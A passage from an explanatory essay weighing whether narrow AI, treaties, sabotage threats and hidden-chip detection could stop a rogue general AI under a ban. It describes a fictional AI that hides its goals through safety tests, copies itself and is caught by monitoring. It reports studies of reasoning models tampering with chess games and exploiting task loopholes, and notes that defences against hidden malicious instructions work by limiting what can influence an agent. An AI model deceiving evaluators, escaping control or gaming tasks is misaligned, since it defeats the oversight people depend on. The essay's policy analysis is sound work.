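| Sovereign | Anything the constitution lets a state do | It would have taken over the functions of government |

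A rogue AI has none of these limits. It can copy itself to any server it breaks into and pay people with stolen money. The defender may have the advantage of lawfully obtained money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Barten and Martin do not claim to know which side gains more, but they point out that if a system could take power through persuasion alone, without committing a crime, an AI police force might never be entitled to stop it.

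A ban on unlicensed general AI would help with that last problem, because police in a compliant state could act as soon as they found such a system, regardless of what it had done. They would still have no authority in the defector's territory. Governments could also give defensive systems wider emergency powers in advance, but Barten and Martin warn that looser rules might themselves endanger citizens.

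Their other main claim, the "single domain theorem", is that if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over the world, the defences in all other domains fail too. This is true almost by definition, but it is easy to overlook. Defenders often take comfort in the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of defence has holes but an attacker rarely finds a path through all of them.

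Extra layers of defense within a domain help the defender, but extra domains help the attacker if losing any one of them is fatal. Suppose an attacker must get through five independent layers, each of which stops half of all attempts. Only about 3% of attempts will succeed. Now suppose the defender must hold five separate domains and has a 90% chance of holding each. The chance of holding all five is only 59%.

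It is much less clear how many domains are decisive in this sense. Barten and Martin suggest that making an extremely deadly bioweapon might be enough, and they call their estimates for particular domains speculative. The theorem also gives defenders no special reason to want a general AI. A general AI could help them look for the weak domain before the attacker did, but it would not protect them if that domain had no good defence.

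Barten and Martin also describe an imaginary contest that the defenders win. LogiCore-7, a general AI that manages logistics, passes its safety tests while concealing a drive to control its network. It hides copies of itself and breaks into warehouse control systems. Monitoring tools detect strange traffic and unusually high computing use, advisory software connects the two warnings, and human operators isolate the system before it can do much damage. Many of these tools could probably be narrow. The story is weak evidence that narrow tools would work, because it is fiction and the operators catch the system early. But it shows that researchers who worry a lot about general AI can imagine ordinary measures defeating it.

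Seth Herd, who commented on their post, thinks such defences could work against roughly human-level AI but not against a superintelligence with superhuman strategy. He expects them to add months or years of safety.

### Rejecting the ban

The view that only general AI can stop general AI can lead to two quite different policies. The simpler is to reject the ban, on the grounds that it would disarm everyone who obeyed it.

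LeCun's public remarks lend some support to this view, although he was talking about openness, not a narrow-only regime. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he criticises people who want to keep AI "under lock and key" for security reasons. He considers the concentration of power in proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". A ban that applied to every company would not concentrate power in the same way, but a successful defector would then have more power than any company has now.

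This policy would also give attackers access to general AI. Without a ban, more people would build general systems, and any of these could escape or be acquired by someone who would misuse it. The good systems would have to defeat these rogue systems nearly every time. LeCun's argument does not show that they would, and Bengio's point about lethal first strikes is a strong reason to doubt it.

### A general AI in reserve

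The other policy is to keep the ban with one exception, a general AI that several states would hold jointly and use only if a rogue system appeared.

Bengio has proposed something close to this: a group of democracies would fund a network of independent, non-profit laboratories whose single mission is to defend humanity safely against rogue AI. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool some of their computers. It would be linked to a global institution such as the United Nations. The laboratories would not be allowed to use their systems to pursue military or economic dominance. Bengio regards the network as a "Plan B" alongside regulation, because some countries may have weak rules and some developers will ignore the rules.

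He wants more than one laboratory so that no single country or company controls the most powerful AI, and because independent groups that shared their results would probably make faster progress. Most importantly for defence, if one laboratory produced a rogue system, the others would have systems at least as capable to oppose it.

The laboratories would also have to keep much of their work secret. A rogue AI could read everything on the internet, so publishing the defences would help it plan around them. Bengio hopes secrecy would keep the defensive systems ahead of rogue ones, which would probably rely on published research.

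Bengio did not design his proposal for a world that had banned general AI, and it would be harder to operate in one. Other states would have to trust that secret laboratories running general AI were purely defensive. A state outside the group might suspect that defence was a cover and start its own covert project. Inspections could reassure it, but more thorough inspections would make the defences less secret. Buterin's warning about treaties that exempt military-adjacent actors also applies, since Bengio expects the laboratories to work closely with national security agencies.

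The reserve would also need to keep up with the threat. States could train a general AI, encrypt it and divide the key among themselves, which would make an accidental escape unlikely. But a system locked away for five years might be badly out of date, and nobody would know how it would behave in a real emergency. If the laboratories kept testing and improving it, they would be running the kind of research programme the ban was meant to stop.

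The most serious objection is that the reserve could become the rogue AI. Bengio acknowledges that an operator might seize control of a defensive system, that all of its operators might lose control of it, and that nobody yet knows how to build such a system with a guarantee of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 1% chance per year of losing its system through escape or theft. The chance of at least one loss over ten years would be slightly less than 10% with a single laboratory and 39% with five independent ones.

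Bengio answers that the other four laboratories could contain the one that failed. This would make each failure less dangerous, but it relies on the good majority winning, which Bengio himself calls "not at all sure" in reply to people who expect good AI to defeat bad AI. The network makes a catastrophe less likely only if the chance of containing an escaped system is high enough to offset the extra chances of an escape.

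Joint custody has a similar difficulty. If all five governments must agree to unlock the system, a thief will find it very hard to use, but any one government can block its use, including one that is secretly the defector. If two are enough, the defenders can respond quickly, but two governments could also take the system for themselves. Requiring three out of five might be a sensible compromise, though it would protect the system only while it is stored. Once researchers were running it, a dishonest employee might be able to copy it without any government's approval.

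Whether a reserve is worth these risks depends partly on how often compliant states would need it. If inspectors could usually find a covert project before it finished its system, those states would be accepting a permanent danger to prepare for a rare emergency. The reserve would be much easier to justify if inspectors usually failed.

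## The view that a hidden project must be found before it succeeds

A third group of researchers thinks compliant states can beat a rogue general AI only before it exists, and their central question is how often inspectors would fail to find a covert project. While the project is still training its system, ordinary police could shut it down, because it consists of a building full of chips, an electricity supply and some employees. Once training ends, the system is a file that its owner can copy to other buildings and countries, and the defenders then have to find every copy.

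Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty based on this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They give two reasons for acting early. First, if a trained system could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control every computer that could run it, which would take far more invasive inspections than controlling training. Second, they expect defences to fail somewhere. Defenders might eventually harden all critical networks, but attackers would probably have capable systems before that work was finished. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. This argument is close to Barten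 and Martin's point about decisive domains and has the same weakness.

### A draft treaty and its enforcement

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would start and lead a coalition that draws in nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

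The draft prohibits any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring. Nobody may keep a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and training uses 40% of that, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and 10,000 chips would take about three days.

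The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable, with exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Compliant states would keep using their existing general models but could not train better ones, so the MIRI regime is closer to the loose reading of "narrow".

Enforcement begins with export controls, which keep AI chips and chip-making equipment away from states outside the agreement. If those controls fail, or a rogue developer appears, the coalition applies diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. After that, states could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues do not list these means, but the obvious ones are sabotage and air strikes.

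Early steps such as sanctions are slow. North Korea tested nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions, and a training run might take only months. Scher and colleagues also accept the risk that a state could openly leave the agreement and quickly build a dangerous system, because their proposal lets existing chips remain in use. If states decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues wanted to preserve the safe use of existing AI. They rely on inspections and political will to offset the added risk.

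### Threatening sabotage

States could also threaten a rival's project without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would face preventive sabotage from its rivals, ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

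Some evidence supports the claim that sabotage is easy. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an investigation which concluded that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading data centres for months. This helps compliant states, since they would not need a general AI to wreck a transformer or a cooling system.

It is much less clear that a rival would believe the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it has to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone. If the project belongs to a nuclear power, the leader who orders an air strike risks nuclear war over an intelligence estimate that might be wrong. The rival could reasonably guess that nobody will give the order. The threat of a covert cyberattack is easier to believe, but such an attack may only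 delay the work. The threat is most credible against weak states, which are the least likely to build a general AI.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND commentators, wants states to rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Nobody would have to carry out a threat that isn't credible, but this approach offers little against a defector who has no interest in restraint.

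MAIM also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proposers acknowledge. A state that sees too little will strike too late, or it may misread what it sees and bomb a harmless site such as a weather-modelling centre. States can't threaten a project that nobody suspects, so sabotage, like the MIRI treaty, depends on somebody finding the project in time.

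### What could give a project away

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a treaty into three jobs: stopping misuse of monitored chips, controlling new chips, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two manageable with today's technology. In the worst case, inspectors could shut down a monitored building, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make AI chips. Finding hidden chips is the job most likely to fail, because a smaller project leaves fewer traces.

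*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance of catching the kind it detects least well, because a defector will choose that kind. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of attempts to misuse monitored chips and 80% of attempts to divert new ones, but only 20% of attempts to use chips hidden before the treaty. A sensible defector will use hidden chips, so the regime's success rate is about 20%. However, using several independent methods to look for the same hidden site raises the chance of finding it. Three methods with a 30% chance each would together find it 66% of the time.

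A chip register would record where every AI chip goes, from the factory to the building where it is used. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make the parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Chips that buyers already have are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred projects of 10,000 chips each.

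Narrow AI could compare sales, shipping and repair records much faster than clerks, and flag chips that seem to be in two places at once or missing. A defector could weaken the chip register by stockpiling chips before it existed or by buying them through front companies, as smugglers of restricted chips already do.

A narrow program could search a utility's records for hidden data centres, which use a lot of electricity at an unusually steady rate. 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW), according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But the search would also find cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges, and analysts would still have to work out which sites were AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some with a capacity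 of up to 500 MW. A defecting government could also withhold the records, and a covert project might generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

**Heat and satellite images.** Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Joshua Clymer built a narrow tool that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that level. Four sites are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this one analysis. There is still some reason to believe it, because the distinctive types of cooling equipment are economic only at large sites. The table shows how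 the signs fade at smaller sites, assuming about 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer might see | Prospect of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A very large power and cooling plant | Difficult to conceal, but possible |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it |
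| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Nothing distinctive to see |

Narrow AI would let analysts screen whole countries instead of a few suspicious places. But the number of candidates grows quickly as analysts look for smaller data centres. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which inspectors could plausibly check one by one. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest sites.

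A defector could make a facility of any size harder to find by hiding it, for example by putting the chips underground or among other industrial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They do not estimate the probability of finding one or how long it would take, partly because intelligence agencies may have secret capabilities.

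Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are doing. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave researchers unsure who uses it. Inspectors might have to go inside, and a state could refuse them entry to a military base.

A covert project has to buy chips, cables, transformers and cooling equipment. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum proposal, compares the search for these purchases to anti-money-laundering work, in which investigators piece together scattered records. AI seems useful for this work. Fortune (2024) reported that in a 2019 US intelligence operation, AI found twice as many suspect companies as human-only analysis. But Fortune described the technology as generative AI, so analysts might lose it under a strict ban. A defector could also split its orders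 among many buyers or give them an innocent explanation, such as a new hospital.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. Investigators could look for AI researchers who similarly stop publishing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. A narrow program could track publications and job changes for that many people, then give human analysts a short list of people to ask about. The defector could evade this by training newcomers whom nobody was watching, or by keeping its researchers officially in their old jobs.

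An informant inside the project, such as an engineer, can tell investigators what the chips are for, which satellites cannot show. Narrow AI helps less with informants, although it can translate documents and check whether a tip agrees with other records. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but greatly increase the amount of false information, so human sources will become more important. Whoever runs the project could reduce the risk of a leak by employing fewer people and telling each of them less, which would be easier if AI did some of the researchers' work.

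The defector can use narrow AI too, for example to forge purchase records or to test whether a disguised building would fool a classifier. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a similar contest over secret nuclear programmes. In the model, proliferators' technology improves with AI along an S-shaped curve, while detection improves in occasional steps. This widens the uncertainty about whether anyone would notice a secret programme. The model rests on assumptions about nuclear weapons, not measurements of AI projects, but it suggests that assessments of narrow AI should count its benefits to defectors as well as to inspectors.

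### How long inspectors would have

The time available depends on how many chips the project has and how efficiently it uses them. The following example is illustrative.

Suppose a defector has 10,000 hidden chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and wants to train a general AI with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This is half of Aguirre's cap. If training uses 40% of the chips' capacity, the arithmetic is:

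- Useful speed: 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second.
- Duration: (5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) ÷ (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about four years.
- Power: at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, roughly 14 MW throughout.

Four years is a long time to keep such a site secret. But the defector does not have to start at once. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same training needs only a ninth of the computation two years later:

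| Growth in efficiency | Length of a run started two years later | Total time, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 4 years | About 6 years |
| 1.5 times a year | About 21 months | About 3 years 9 months |
| 3 times a year | About 5 months | About 2 years 5 months |

With a threefold improvement each year, a defector who waits before starting finishes about eighteen months earlier than one who starts immediately. The chips can also stay switched off during the wait, so they draw no power and give off no heat.

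Inspectors are much less likely to find a project that needs a shorter run. If they had a 3% chance of finding the running site each month, they would find it about 77% of the time over four years, 47% over 21 months, and 14% over five months. Nobody has measured the real monthly chance, and it would vary, but inspections that usually catch slow projects could still miss most fast ones.

More chips also shorten the run but make it easier to detect. With 100,000 chips, the defector could finish in about five months without waiting for better algorithms, but would need 140 MW of power.

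The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed a verified agreement between the United States and China, called Plan A, and has tried to estimate how many chips a defector could divert. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count. With that many, the illustrative run would take about seven weeks.

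The group has also considered a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the agreement. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% confidence interval) of the world's AI computing power without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. According to the same discussion, the median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection. This many chips could finish the illustrative run in ten days. If they were H100s, they would also use about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors, so they would be very hard to hide once they were running. The group reports substantial uncertainty and says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

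These figures are more worrying for a narrow-only regime than for Plan A. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox explain that under Plan A, a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects. A narrow-only regime has no transparent general AI projects, so a defector would only have to finish before an inspector arrived.

### Spreading the work over many sites

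A defector could also divide the chips among many small buildings. This used to be impractical because chips that train one model have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had found a way to train across separate data centres with about a hundredth of the usual communication. The method weakens the assumption that a large training run needs one large building, but it does not show that a secret network of tiny sites could train a frontier model.

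If the defector in the example used 100 sites with 100 chips each, every site would draw only about 0.14 MW and might fit in a shipping container. Satellites would be almost no help in finding them, which is a good reason to put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for suspicious buildings. But the project would need 100 leases, 100 internet connections and people to repair the machines. If each site had an independent 1% chance of exposure per year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one being exposed in the first year, and investigators might then follow its connections to the others. Using small sites therefore makes each one harder to find without necessarily making the whole project safer, and the advantage depends on how quickly the project can finish.

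### How far a research ban would help

Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a job that had needed 10,000 chips would need about 40. If the factor were 1.5 instead, the job would still need about 1,300. Inspectors would be looking for a few racks of computers in the first case and a modest data centre in the second. The rate therefore affects the chance of finding a hidden project about as much as the quality of the inspectors does.

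Nobody can be confident about the rate, because the historical average includes some very large jumps. Ho and colleagues, whose work Scher and colleagues cite, estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery would reduce the four-year run to under seven months, and inspectors might have no warning. If much of the average comes from such jumps, progress in an ordinary year may be slower than threefold, but a treaty designed for that pace could fail suddenly when a jump occurred.

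Hardware also improves, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After two years, the site in the example would need about 5.5 MW instead of 14 MW, which is below the level at which Clymer's program worked. However, a defector could benefit only by obtaining new chips, which the treaty should make much harder to get than old ones.

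A research ban is meant to slow algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates informally that a ban would cut the effort devoted to frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. It calls this figure speculative and dependent on how credible enforcement is. The reasoning is that most researchers would not commit a crime for their work, and that the field would become socially unacceptable. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs, which would remain legal, used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

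Cutting effort by 90% may slow progress by less than 90%. Suppose efficiency currently triples each year. If its growth rate falls in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would improve efficiency by only about 12% a year, and the defector would gain nothing by waiting. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so the last nine-tenths of them may contribute less than the first tenth. If the growth rate falls with the square root of effort, efficiency would still improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year. So the slower rate in the worked example, 1.5 times a year, could occur even if the ban had worked quite well.

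The defector might also progress faster than the world average, since a government could protect its own researchers from prosecution and pay them generously. MIRI replies, in a post on covert projects, that frontier development takes considerable know-how that few people have, and that social pressure would keep many of them from joining. The project would also lose the steady supply of published ideas. These are serious handicaps, particularly for a small state or a company.

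Criminal penalties and social stigma would matter less if AI systems did the research, because neither would deter an AI system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects AI to do a substantial share of this work, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement begins. A defector who kept a capable system might then need very few human researchers. The project would still need computers to test its ideas, which could expose it, but nobody outside the leading companies knows how much computing power frontier research requires. If small experiments are enough, the research could continue in places inspectors would not think to visit.

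### Stolen and retained models

Everything so far assumes that the defector has to train a general AI. The problem is much harder if one already exists. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. A spy might steal them, or a company ordered to delete them might secretly keep a copy. The defector could then skip the long training run that inspectors were hoping to find.

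Theft is a realistic possibility. The investigation that TIME described concluded that attackers could steal models from today's leading data centres, and that even the most advanced ones under construction were probably vulnerable. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests that a national AI project would probably need even stricter security than most of the facilities where the US government handles its most sensitive secrets, which have thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers cut off from outside networks.

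A stolen model could run on a small amount of equipment. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, so they could run a single copy. The MIRI draft treaty prohibits large training runs, but it would allow anyone to keep that many chips outside a monitored facility.

The defector would probably want to train the stolen model further, perhaps to remove its safety restrictions or improve it at a particular task. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for such training. A hundred chips like those in the worked example would reach that limit in about a month. They would fit in an ordinary-looking container, and the training could finish before investigators had checked the first suspicious purchase.

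Inspectors would find it very hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy of a model. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with what a factory should have produced, but a company that erases a model in front of inspectors might have another copy on a disk in a safe. Informants are probably the best source of evidence, because at least one person has to know about the copy. Better security before the ban would help prevent theft, but it would not stop a government or company that chose to cheat.

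Scher and colleagues mainly propose stopping development before anyone has trained a dangerous system. This is logical, but the whole approach then depends on when the agreement starts. If states ban general AI while the best models are still fairly weak, a defector who keeps a copy of one poses a limited threat and would need a conspicuous training run to improve it much. If they wait until a model can already do serious damage, inspectors may have nothing large left to find.

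Even then, 16 chips would not be enough to run the hundreds of thousands of copies of a rogue system that Bengio fears. The system would have to acquire far more computers, and each purchase or theft would be another chance for someone to notice. By then, however, it might already be spreading on networks.

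## Whether a narrow system can cope with an attack outside its domain

Hardly anyone denies that a narrow system can beat a general one in the domain it was built for. People disagree about whether compliant states could rely on such systems against a rogue general AI, which can choose a different domain to attack. For example, an AI that cannot get past a bank's fraud detector may be able to blackmail the bank's engineers instead, which the detector cannot prevent.

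Suppose both sides have a skill score out of 100 in each of five domains. The attacker scores 70 in all of them. The defenders score 95 in four and 40 in the fifth, because nobody has built a good tool for it. The defenders' average is 84, but the attacker will still win in the fifth domain if it finds that gap. How much this matters depends on whether losing that domain would be fatal, as Barten and Martin fear, and on whether the defenders find the gap first.

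### Where specialists still win

Chess allows the clearest comparisons because players have ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated *R* should score 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*S* − *R*)/400</sup>) points per game against an opponent rated *S*, so a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent should score about 0.91 points per game.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated several systems on the scale of the website Lichess, based on 32 games each against chess engines of varying strength. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. Queen, a far smaller model that the researchers built for chess, reached 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. At these ratings, Queen should take about 95% of the points against Gemini.

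Dedicated engines are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, though on a different scale from Lichess's. These engines also keep improving. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a new network that added more than 100 points to Leela's rating, compared with about 46 points from 14 months of recent work on Stockfish.

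General models are improving quickly too. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models, most of which could not consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. The best of those rated against an engine, OpenAI's o3, reached about 758. Bhaskar and colleagues used different opponents and a different scale, so the jump from 758 to more than 2000 indicates progress only roughly, but it is a large jump.

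The gap is wider in predicting protein structures, the task AlphaFold was built for. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without tools. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224. A random walk, a chain that turns in arbitrary directions, scored about 0.14. ESMFold, a specialist program, scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on the larger test sets from which the 180 proteins came.

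Specialised software does not always outperform general AI models. In one protein-design task in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), searches guided by general models beat an evolutionary algorithm by 60% to 104%. But the algorithm was a basic one, so the result is weak evidence about how general models compare with the best specialised software.

A general attacker can also use narrow systems, which is a more serious problem for defenders. The chat models did badly at folding because they had no tools, and Liu and colleagues describe existing AI agents that run a folding program and read the result. Anyone can download Stockfish. A general AI can also write narrow tools, although not yet the best ones. According to *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), chess engines written with AI coding agents reached about 2100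 Elo, compared with more than 3500 for the top engines. A narrow system's advantage over a general AI therefore protects compliant states only if the attacker cannot get the same tool or has no use for it.

### Tampering with the game

A chess engine's skill at choosing moves is also useless against an opponent that tampers with the game. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, set the chess engine Stockfish against reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that these models, including o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1, tampered with the game in a substantial fraction of trials instead of losing it. Two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried this only after a hint that normal play would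 not succeed.

This was one artificial test, but models behave similarly outside chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave frontier models eight kinds of task that each contained a loophole. In one, a model that had missed its sales quota could reach it by recording an invalid sale. Every model exploited the loophole at least some of the time in most of the tasks. They also compared four pairs of open models, and in each pair the version with more reasoning training exploited loopholes more often, by between 32% and 170%. Explicitly telling models not to exploit loopholes made them do it less often but did not stop them entirely.

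In both sets of tests, the researchers had left a security gap for the model, and finding one in a well-defended bank would be much harder. Such gaps can also be easy to close. In Kolasani and colleagues' chess test, a model could only look at the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move, and a separate program checked every request. This left the model no obvious way to rewrite the board, and the designers needed neither a stronger chess engine nor a cheating detector.

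### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Even inside its domain, a narrow system may face situations its training did not cover. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network while planning its moves. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

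The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Yet the attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that it lost to human amateurs.

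In December 2022 KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training to repair the weakness. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against a repaired version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each one. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with only about 64 search steps per move, so all the results below are against very strong opponents.

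| Repair | How newly trained attackers did |
|---|---|
| Continued training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | Won 56% of games at 65,536 search steps per move |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo trained against each other in turn | One won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096; another won 42% at 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | Won 78% at 65,536 steps |

The repairs increased the computing power needed to attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stayed the same took little. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Defense is difficult because the attacker moves last and needs only one attack that still works.

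These studies show that it is unsafe to trust any single trained system just because its average performance is excellent. They do not show that a general AI would defend better. The attacker was itself a narrow system, and Tseng and colleagues note that large language models also fail badly against deliberately misleading inputs. Compliant states could make their tools harder to attack by keeping them secret, since Wang and colleagues' attacker needed a great deal of practice against a copy of KataGo. But secrecy would not protect them completely. The same attacker won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong programs it had never trained on, and a human expert who studied its games learned to beat several Go programs without a computer's help.

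### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety helps to explain these failures. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), stated it in the 1950s. It holds that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances it must counter. A thermostat that can only switch on a heater can keep a house warm in winter but can't cool it in a heatwave.

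In the simplest version there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, and no single response turns two disturbances into the same outcome. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. Suppose a rogue system has 12 ways to attack a water company, which has four responses. At least three outcomes are possible, so if "the water stays clean" is the only acceptable one, some attacks will succeed. The company can reach a single outcome by increasing its responses to 12 or by reducing the possible attacks to four.

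The law gives only a minimum, because a company with 12 responses could still choose the wrong one. It can also make the defender's task look harder than it is, because one response often works against many attacks. For example, a company can shut off a contaminated supply without knowing how the contamination got there. Defenders should therefore count only the kinds of attack that need different responses.

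Much of the variety in a general attacker's options comes from combining domains. With ten domains and 20 possible moves in each, there are 200 single moves but 18,000 ways to pair moves from two different domains. The pairs hardly matter if defenders can block each harmful move separately, but they do matter when each move looks innocent by itself, like the fake invoice and the rented warehouse in the earlier example.

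A defender who adds responses has to keep up with whatever the attacker invents, which is the same difficulty that strategy-stealing has under a ban. Removing the attacker's options requires less foresight. An engineer who disconnects a valve from the internet does not need to predict how someone would have hacked it. Barriers that rest on mathematics or physics are useful for the same reason.

Before developing the ring attack, Wang and colleagues trained a simpler attacker that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing when a pass might change the result. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before, but the rule did not stop the ring attack that came next. *AutoDojo*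 (2026), which tests AI agents against hidden malicious instructions, also found that the most robust defences restrict what can influence an agent's actions rather than try to recognise malicious text.

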